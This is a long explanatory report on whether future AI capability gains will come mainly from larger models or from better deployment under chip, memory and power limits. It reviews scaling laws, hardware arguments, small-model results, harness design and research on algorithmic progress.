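# Larger models or better deployment: where AI capability gains will come from under physical limits

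## What counts as a larger model, better deployment and a capability gain

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and other output by predicting what comes next in a sequence. Since about 2020, the companies that build them have made them more capable by training larger models on more data and by finding better ways to run existing models, such as giving a model a web browser or more time to reason. Both approaches need electricity, chips and memory, which are in limited supply, and researchers and engineers disagree about which will bring the next large gains. One group expects these gains to come from using models better within the limits. Another expects larger models to remain the main source. A third holds that the hardware companies use to run models for their users determines how large those models can be.

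Part of the disagreement is about definitions. People use "larger model" for almost any model that cost more to develop, and "capability" for anything from solving an open problem in mathematics to answering a customer's email cheaply.

### Parameters, tokens, training and inference

A model's size is its number of parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, so a token averaged about seven tenths of a word.

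During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors. Inference means running the trained model, without changing its parameters, to produce output such as a chatbot reply.

Kaplan and colleagues worked out what each of these costs by counting arithmetic operations. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 6N operations per training token. For D training tokens:

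Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Inference compute ≈ 2 × N per token

This report measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and running it takes about 2. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Because running a model takes a third as much compute per token, its total compute in service matches its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which for GPT-3 is about 900 billion.

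These calculations require figures that companies have mostly stopped disclosing. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret, but Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* reported outside estimates between 400 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) gave an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the model's training compute.

Many models are now mixtures of experts, made up of many sub-networks, of which only a few run for each token. For these models, N in both formulas is the number of active parameters, those used to produce a given token. Google's GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters in total but used only a small share of them at a time. Such a model can take up a lot of memory but need little computation per token, so any comparison of model size has to specify total or active parameters.

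The formulas also leave out the computation that relates each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because their models mostly handled 1,024 tokens at a time. In a model of their standard design, the omitted computation equals the counted computation when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a width of 10,000, that happens at 120,000 tokens. A model working through a large body of code can therefore require well over 2N operations per token.

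### The scaling law

Researchers measure a language model's error as its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a power law as training compute C grew:

L = (C₀ / C)^α, with α about 0.05

C₀ is a constant that depends on the data. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and 0.05 is very small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Forethought uses the same exponent to calculate that halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million.

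This version of the law has no floor, although nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put one in:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have. The next term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for finite training data. Everything above E is reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 models, but their fitting program stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication by the research organization Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and estimated E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

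The 11% figure is a cut in total loss, though it is often misreported as a cut in reducible loss. For reducible loss, Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give an exponent of 0.178, which means that ten times the compute removes about 34%. The original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues imply an exponent of 0.155 and a cut of 30%. Pearce and Song attribute the gap between the Kaplan and Hoffmann results to the small models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, their way of counting parameters and the lack of an irreducible loss term in their fit.

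For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute, divided well between model size and training data, would lower the total to about 1.92. That would cut the reducible loss by a third but the total loss by less than 3%, so the same training run can look like a large gain or a small one depending on which figure is reported.

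A modest fall in a model's average error can go with a large change in its usefulness. By Forethought's figures, GPT-3 took about 70 times the training compute of GPT-2. With an exponent of 0.05, that should lower the loss by about 19%. Asterisk describes GPT-2's text as becoming repetitive after about a paragraph and GPT-3's as reliably on topic. No scaling formula of this kind predicts which skills will appear. The scaling law also describes only the range that people have tested. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, treats it as a local empirical model whose slope varies between experimental settings.

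### Four ways to gain

A developer who wants more from AI can change four things.

| Source of gain | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | Number of parameters | Nothing in particular; training data usually grows too |
| Longer or better training | Training tokens, data quality, training method | Number of parameters |
| More tools, context or thinking time | What the model can use while it works on a task | The trained model |
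| More output from fixed hardware | Software, number formats, scheduling of requests | Chips and power |

Longer or better training is neither a larger model nor better deployment, though both sides of the dispute claim it. The clearest case is an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which already had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same training compute, they built Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.16, compared with 0.18 for Gopher. Chinchilla also takes a quarter as much compute to produce each token.

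Chinchilla was neither a larger model nor a better way to run an existing one. Supporters of scale can still cite it because it came from a scaling law and a very large training run, and supporters of deployment can cite it because it outperformed a larger model.

The experiment also changed what "scaling up" involves. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times, and the replication by Besiroglu and colleagues supports an optimum of around 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore often train on far more tokens per parameter to get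 a small model that is cheap to run. Training compute can rise a great deal in this way while model size stays the same.

Post-training causes similar confusion. The term covers further training after the main run, often aimed at particular skills such as programming. It changes the model's parameters, so it counts as training, though some readers will treat its gains as evidence for deployment. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, improvements come increasingly from this stage. IBM's *What's next for AI?* does not separate training from deployment. It quotes Seyed Emadi, a professor of operations, as saying that in 2025 "we stopped making models bigger and started making them wiser". One of its examples is a Chinese model that, by IBM's account, needed a tenth of the usual training compute, which is a case of better training.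 Another is models that reason for longer before they answer, which uses test-time compute, meaning computation spent on one task after training.

A workable test is whether the parameters change, but it does not sort every case cleanly. Reasoning models gain both from training that teaches them to use long deliberation well and from the tokens they use deliberating on each task. Separating the two gains requires running the same trained model with short and with long thinking. Distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, counts as better training of the small model, but somebody must first build the large one. Quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, alters the parameters slightly, but its purpose is to save memory and time, so it fits best under more output from fixed hardware.

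Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for such comparisons, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. They estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed gave improvements equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold. Their survey covers fine-tuning as well as tools and prompting, so a compute-equivalent gain can combine the effects of better training and better use of a fixed model.

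### Three meanings of "capability gain"

A capability gain can mean an increase in frontier capability, affordable capability or total work. Frontier capability is the hardest task that any AI system can do, whatever the cost. Affordable capability is what a typical user can get done at a given price and within a tolerable wait. Total work is the amount of work that AI does across the economy.

Frontier capability and affordable capability can rise at different times. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models what happens when training becomes more efficient. A given level of performance becomes cheaper (the access effect), and a given budget achieves higher performance (the performance effect). In the paper's illustration, the largest investor reaches a new capability first. An actor with a moderate budget reaches it after further efficiency gains,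 by which time the largest investor has reached more advanced capabilities. The same technical advance raises both frontier capability for the largest investor and the capability that the actor with a moderate budget can afford.

An invented case shows how the answer to the larger-or-better-deployed question can depend on the meaning. Suppose that a new, larger model can prove a theorem that no other system can prove, and that a smaller model reads invoices just as well as the large one. The large model costs $1 per million tokens and the small one 10 cents, about the gap that Hindustan Times' *How the AI Boom Ends*, an opinion column, reported between some models from American laboratories and comparable Chinese ones with downloadable parameters. Judged by frontier capability, the whole gain comes from the larger model. An accountant with $100 a month can have 100 million tokens of invoices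 read by the large model or a billion by the small one, so for her the gain comes from cheap service. Total work rises only if she has more invoices to read. If she does not, she saves $90 and AI does exactly as much as before. (The real price gap proves nothing about model size, since profit margins differ too and the American laboratories seldom disclose parameter counts.)

People in this debate often use the same terms with different meanings without noticing. In *The Real Question in AI Today*, Rai, who runs the AI company Staqu Technologies, doubts that ever larger models are the most meaningful direction for AI, because many businesses need systems that are reliable, affordable and fitted to their own data. Rai may well be right about Staqu's customers. But the argument concerns affordable capability and total work, and someone who expects a larger model to solve the next open scientific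 problem could accept all of it.

### The physical limits

Training and deployment draw on the same limited power, chips, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and time, and a chip can't train the next model while it is answering users. Asterisk gives the compute available for training as training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilization, where utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a real workload achieves. The same formula gives the compute available for a day of inference. Memory capacity determines how many chips a model must occupy. A 30-billion-parameter model fills about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, by Rai's figures, and training needs more memory for the quantities that update the parameters. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. Too little bandwidth leaves chips idle during training, and it often limits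 inference more severely because a model generates its output one token at a time, as Gschwind explains in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*. Inference speed also limits some post-training methods, which have the model generate long attempts at a task and then learn from the results.

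## The case that better deployment will matter more than larger models

Some people expect more from deployment than from larger models because of the physics of chips. Others point to the record of small models, the mathematics of diminishing returns, or what customers will pay for. These arguments are not all compatible, because one relies on steady hardware progress that supporters of another deny.

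### Computation is physical

Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made the argument from physics in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Dettmers thinks that forecasts of AGI owe too much to Oxford philosophy and to the rationalist culture of the San Francisco Bay Area. He says they overlook that "computation is physical", in a paragraph reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (Appel, 2025). A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and fetching takes time and energy. In a larger memory, numbers are on average farther from the circuits that need them. By Dettmers's account, the time and energy needed to move data increase quadratically.

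*Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning* (Dettmers, 2023), an earlier buying guide to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, shows how this limits speed. Its deliberately simplified example counts the clock cycles a chip needs to multiply two small matrices. An ordinary GPU takes 504 cycles: 200 to fetch data from main memory, 272 to move it around inside the chip and 32 to do the arithmetic. Adding tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices, cuts the arithmetic to one cycle and the total to 235. This makes the arithmetic 32 times faster but the whole job only about twice as fast. A later feature fetches the next block of data while the chip works on the current one, which cuts the total to 200 cycles. Almost all of that time is spent moving data or waiting for it, and even infinitely fast arithmetic would save only one more cycle.

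Dettmers sees the same pattern in recent hardware. He argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once. Lower precision is the clearest example. Going from 16 bits per number to 8, and then from 8 to 4, roughly doubles how many numbers a chip can move and multiply each time. After that, precision can be halved only twice more before it reaches 1 bit.

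If hardware stops improving, developers can increase training compute only by buying more chips. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a historical growth rate of fivefold a year for the compute in training runs, and assumes that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year. Sustaining that growth requires spending to rise about 3.6-fold a year. With no hardware progress, spending has to rise fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years. Dettmers expects scaling to last one or two more years, ending between December 2026 and December 2027, so nobody can check the forecast yet. After that, he expects value to come from economic diffusion, the spread of existing AI through ordinary businesses.

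His date for the hardware peak is the weakest part of this. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, an older forecast based on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, also predicts a plateau, but between 2027 and 2035. It puts the ceiling at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, reaches about 6.7 × 10¹³, so speed could still increase by a factor of 1.5 to 15 before any gains from lower precision. The forecast covers speed, not speed per dollar, so it doesn't settle what happened in 2018.

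Dettmers's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premises alone. Slow memory limits inference at least as much as training, so a hardware stall would make deployment harder too. Deployment will matter more only if software and adoption have more room left to improve than training does.

### How much slack the chips have

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, replied to Dettmers the same month with an essay titled "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu is also vice president of kernels (the low-level programs that carry out operations on a chip) at Together AI, which runs open models for customers and rents out GPUs. The company therefore gains when customers believe that better software can get more from existing hardware. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarizes the essay, puts hardware utilization at about 20% for recent training runs such as those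 of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and often below 10% for inference. Fu adds that today's models were trained on old hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs have barely begun to produce models. He also considers current models already useful, for example in helping engineers write GPU kernels.

Only some of this evidence supports the case for better deployment. Low utilization in inference does, because raising it from 5% to 10% would let the same chips serve twice as many tokens, and so does the usefulness of current models. The low utilization in training and the lag behind new clusters are instead reasons to expect larger training runs, as Fu himself concludes.

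Using training hardware more fully would improve models only modestly. Doubling utilization from 20% to 40% doubles the compute that goes into a model, which removes about 10% of the reducible loss, given the exponent of 0.155 from the original Chinchilla fit. Going from 20% to perfect utilization, which no real workload achieves, would multiply compute by five, as much as training compute has historically grown in one year.

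Fu takes low utilization as room for improvement, but it could also reflect a hardware limit. Dettmers's 2023 guide put utilization at 45 to 65% for training a model of GPT-3's size, and his argument would predict a fall to 20% if arithmetic units have sped up faster than the memory that feeds them. The older and newer figures are also hard to compare because DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 are mixtures of experts, which make it harder to keep the hardware busy. How much of the unused capacity engineers can recover depends on serving techniques, such as handling many users' requests together.

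Fu and Dettmers discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026). According to the episode notes, they still disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI's impact comes from usefulness and diffusion. Both urged listeners to use agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Their agreement is probably more informative for this debate than the titles of their essays, because Fu expects much more from hardware than Dettmers does and still puts great weight on how people use the models they have.

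### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) makes a different argument, based on how finished models have performed. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in an essay on regulation, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main evidence is that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker also plots two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and finds the pattern is systematic.

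Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute: fine-tuning on instructions, distillation, training on human preferences, step-by-step reasoning and retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents to read. She points out that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pre-training, the main training run. Hooker has a stake in the outcome, since *Bigger models will no longer be performant* mentions that she is a co-founder of the start-up Adaption Labs. She previously worked at Cohere and Google DeepMind.

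Her comparisons do not isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in much more than parameter count. Falcon 180B came out in September 2023 and Llama-3 8B in April 2024. Their developers reported training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Training compute can be estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama-3 8B and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama-3 8B therefore has 4% of Falcon's parameters but used 19% as much training compute, so its win over Falcon is less surprising than the parameter counts suggest.

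However, more training does not explain the whole result. The corrected scaling formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a reducible loss of about 0.20 for Llama-3 8B and 0.11 for Falcon 180B, so Falcon should still be the better model if only parameters and tokens mattered. The formula comes from another developer's data and is only a rough guide here, but it suggests that Llama 3 gained a good deal from things the formula leaves out, such as cleaner data and better post-training. That supports Hooker's claim about techniques, but under this report's definitions, most of those techniques count as better training, not better deployment.

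Isolating the effect of size requires comparing models from the same year and developer, trained on the same data. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 alongside the small one and trained both on the same data. By Meta's figures, the instruction-tuned version of the larger model scored 82.0 on MMLU, and that of the smaller scored 68.4. The leaderboard trend has the same weakness as the pairs of models from different years, because later submissions benefit from techniques published since the earlier ones.

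Hooker's evidence shows that a buyer in 2024 had no reason to run a large model from 2022 or 2023, but it does not show that a developer with the newest techniques would gain nothing by applying them to a larger model. If scaling laws cannot predict which skills will appear with scale, as she argues, they also cannot predict that new skills will stop appearing.

### When small budgets catch up

Gundlach and colleagues, at the MIT research group FutureTech, offer a reason to expect small budgets to go on catching up. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows every year, with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and better algorithms, and both follow the same scaling law:

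L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is effective compute, meaning the raw operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8, or about 3.9, every year. The leader's spending also grows 3.57-fold a year, which brings its total growth to about 14-fold. The gap in loss after t years is then:

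Gap(t) = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

C₀ is the common starting point, about 10²⁰ FLOP for $1,000. Both terms shrink towards zero as the two models approach the loss floor of 1.7. The leader's term shrinks faster, so the gap widens at first. It eventually narrows, because the leader has almost no reducible loss left while the meek developer is still improving.

With these values, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years. *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, Murray's article for MIT Sloan, gives roughly five. With an exponent close to the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the peak comes after about ten years. The table below follows from the equations. Its last column uses Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the average number of tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts text better.

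| Years from start | Meek budget | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Tokens needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $1,000 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $336 million | 0.09 | 30 |
| 15 | $1,000 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 79 |

The gap narrows, and the leader spends an enormous amount to keep what remains of it. But after 15 years an ideal observer could still pick out the better model from a paragraph of text, so "converge" is a strong word for this. The table also shows that the leader's spending cannot follow the assumed path for long, but in the paper's test, halting the growth in spending after five years made little difference to the gap.

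Dettmers's view of hardware is a stronger challenge, because the argument depends partly on chips getting cheaper. If hardware progress stopped and all else stayed the same, the peak would come at 4.1 years instead of 3.3. The argument would still hold, because it depends mostly on better algorithms. It would be weakened more if those algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones, or if leading companies kept them secret.

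Gundlach and colleagues expect much faster convergence for the many people who only run models and never train them. They assume that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, the slowest of several published estimates, so a fixed budget runs a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Because optimal training compute grows with the square of model size, this corresponds to an 81-fold annual increase in training compute, far above the leader's 14-fold growth. At that rate, a user with a small budget can soon run something close to the best model available. But nobody can rent a model better than the best one in existence, so cheaper inference alone gives more people access to what the leader has built without advancing the frontier.

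The data fit the version of the argument about users better than the version about developers. Gundlach and colleagues used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in May 2025 to compare models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price. The gap between the two groups on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had narrowed quickly. When they grouped models by parameter count as a stand-in for training budget, the gap looked constant or growing, though they call those data inconclusive.

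### When small differences in error matter greatly

All of this measures the gap in loss, which is not what customers pay for. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities barely affect loss. Arithmetic, for instance, makes up a very small share of ordinary text, but a model has to learn its rules to predict that share. They are also unsure whether their result holds when a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the model is then no longer learning to match a fixed body of human writing.

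*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that whether the gap closes depends on whether the measure of performance has an upper limit. On an exam scored from 0 to 100%, both developers eventually get close to the top, so the gap eventually vanishes. On a measure without a limit, the gap vanishes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. If performance instead grows in line with log C, the leader pulls ahead by the same amount every year indefinitely, because its effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the meek developer's grows 3.9-fold.

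Two models can look nearly equal on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right and can't correct mistakes. A model that fails on 1% of steps will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time, while one that fails on 0.1% will complete it about 99% of the time, a difference many users would hardly notice. But the longest task they can complete half the time is about 69 steps for the weaker model and 693 for the stronger one. Fogelson and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why the gap persists on time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.

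Greater reliability, however, takes far more compute. By one estimate using the Chinchilla exponent, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much. Some tasks also have a natural ceiling. A chess program on a cheap phone can already beat any human player, so a stronger one adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans, though it is very valuable to someone who has to beat another program. When the best system takes the whole prize, as when a contract goes to the top bidder, even a tiny lead is valuable.

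This makes the MIT argument strong for affordable capability and weak for frontier capability. An office that needs invoices read correctly will care less and less which model it uses, because accuracy has a maximum, while a laboratory that wants an AI to work unaided for weeks has no such limit in sight. Extra test-time compute also brings diminishing returns on benchmarks with a maximum score, and Fogelson and colleagues report sharply diminishing returns on time horizon as well.

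### Cost and reliability as the barrier

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that capability was no longer what held back adoption. Existing models made many products possible, but companies were not building them because of cost and other obstacles, such as unreliable output. Agents make both problems worse. They may call a model tens or hundreds of times for one task, which raises the cost, and each added step is another chance to fail. At 99% reliability per step, a 50-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time.

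The two inferred from prices that newer models were smaller, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed sizes. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was similar or better, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as the older Claude 3 Opus and was more capable. They still expected training compute to grow, because small models need long training. They thought there might be a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none, and compared AI to airliners, which stopped getting faster in the 1970s when airlines began to prefer fuel economy.

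OpenAI's later withdrawal of GPT-4.5 fits their argument well. The company released this very large model in February 2025. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "magic", and that the company deprecated it in April and shut it down in July. OpenAI never disclosed the model's size, and a company may withdraw a model for several reasons, but this one evidently wasn't useful enough to justify the scarce chips it ran on.

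Other developments count against the argument. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, with Benedikt Ströbl, wrote that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. Spending on training did not level off either. In July 2026, Fogelson and colleagues wrote that revenue had grown fast enough to justify exponentially growing compute, but warned that this might not last.

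It is less clear which side the rise of agents supports. By January 2026, Fu considered them good enough to help with GPU kernels, work he had regarded as among the hardest tests for them. If agents could not do such work in 2024 at any price, then capability was a barrier, at least for that work. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that agents lacked reliability instead. But reliability and capability are difficult to separate in multi-step tasks, because a model that makes fewer mistakes per step can also complete longer tasks. Developers can reduce those mistakes by training a better model or by adding tools and checks around an existing one, so unreliable output alone does not favor either approach.

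Vendors now make much the same case as Narayanan and Kapoor, often with less care. IBM and Staqu, cited earlier on wiser and better-fitted models, sell AI systems to businesses and would rather not compete on the size of training runs. Together AI earns money from efficient inference. Companies that sell chips or access to the largest models have the opposite incentive. Vendors do know what their customers complain about, and complaints about price and errors are useful evidence on affordable capability. But those complaints are little evidence of what a larger model could do for a customer with a harder problem.

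## The case that larger models will keep leading

People who expect larger models to keep leading can accept that price and errors hold many customers back today. But they argue that workarounds for a weak model lose their value when a stronger one arrives, and that computation contributes more than ingenuity to making models stronger.

Sutton (2019) makes the best-known argument for this in *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concludes that general methods able to use more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. He argues that this happens because the price of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan their projects as if the amount available were fixed. With a fixed amount, building human knowledge into a program is one of the few ways to improve it, and it works for a while. Then much more computation becomes available, and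 a simpler method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one.

Chess is his clearest example. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less.

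These examples favor computation in general more than large models in particular. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Learning corresponds to training, but a chess program searches while it plays, which is test-time compute. The lesson also depends on computation getting cheaper. If Dettmers is right that hardware progress is nearly over, developers can still buy more chips, but they will be closer to the situation in which Sutton grants that human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance.

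### Scaffolding that newer models made unnecessary

Today's hand-built cleverness is often in the harness, the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. Anthropic has published an engineer's account of building a harness for programming sessions that last several hours. An earlier version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too soon as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The harness therefore cleared the window and started a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the project. These resets took extra time and tokens and made the harness more complicated. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so the resets "had become dead weight", as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* puts it, and the engineer removed them.

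Claude Opus 4.6 also made it unnecessary for the harness to divide each project into sprints, in which the model built one feature at a time. The engineer removed the sprints, and the new model programmed coherently for more than two hours.

Two other parts of the harness still helped. A planning agent expanded a short request into a full specification, and without it the model built simpler programs. An evaluating agent tried out the finished program and reported faults, such as a record button that captured no sound in a music program built with Opus 4.6. The engineer concluded that as models improve, useful harness work moves to harder tasks rather than shrinking. This weakens the comparison with chess, where by Sutton's account search simply won. The evidence is also limited to a few projects, judged mostly by the person who built the harness.

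Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* gives a cleaner comparison, because only the model changed. On BrowseComp, which tests how well an agent searches for information, the harness let each model summarize its earlier context to make room for more. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how much room it had for this. Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%, so the stronger models got more out of the same harness. But Anthropic does not disclose the models' size or training compute, so the gains came from newer models that were not necessarily larger.

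### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the progress from better algorithms may depend on larger training runs. They started from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

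They use the compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues, but let the gain depend on the amount of compute. A new algorithm with a gain of f(C) needs only C / f(C) compute to match what the old one achieves with C. The new algorithm is scale-invariant if f stays the same for small and large training runs, and scale-dependent if f changes.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model at a time and then retrain the model. Their model had only 3.6 million parameters and was a transformer, the 2017 network design behind most current language models. For each variant, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

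| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer method of updating parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |
| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Different schedules for the size of each update | Less than 1.05× |

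The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the gains measured separately for four of the components gives 3.55×, but reverting all four together showed a gain of only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts do not fit together. The total gain was 7.9×, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the older design that reads text one token at a time. Adding outside estimates for better data, mixtures of experts and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) brings the total to about 76×, far short of 22,000×.

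To see whether scale explained the difference, they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The irreducible loss is 1.9. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM, so ten times the compute removes 19% of a transformer's reducible loss but only 14% of an LSTM's. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, the gap is about 77 times, somewhat above the 10 to 50 times at large scale in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A transformer without the main refinements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so those refinements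 helped about equally at every size tested.

The other scale-dependent gain came from following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice, instead of Kaplan's, on how to divide compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the original Chinchilla formula instead of training models to measure it. Their equation gives 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 46× at 10²⁵ FLOP.

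Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352× gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× to the new division of compute and 2.6× to everything else, which multiply to about 3,360×. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total when the gains are compared by their logarithms, as Gundlach and colleagues do because the gains multiply. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over the same period might be only 20×, less than the 32× they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

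This is a problem for the argument that developers with small budgets can catch up. Some of the same researchers had made that argument, assuming that algorithms improve equally fast for everyone. If the best algorithms help large training runs more, a small developer falls further behind and takes longer to catch up.

These numbers are uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 result extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360× to as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×, even when the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also tuned large transformers far more than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. An earlier version of the work gave a total above 20,000× for runs near 10²³ FLOP, and people still quote that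 figure.

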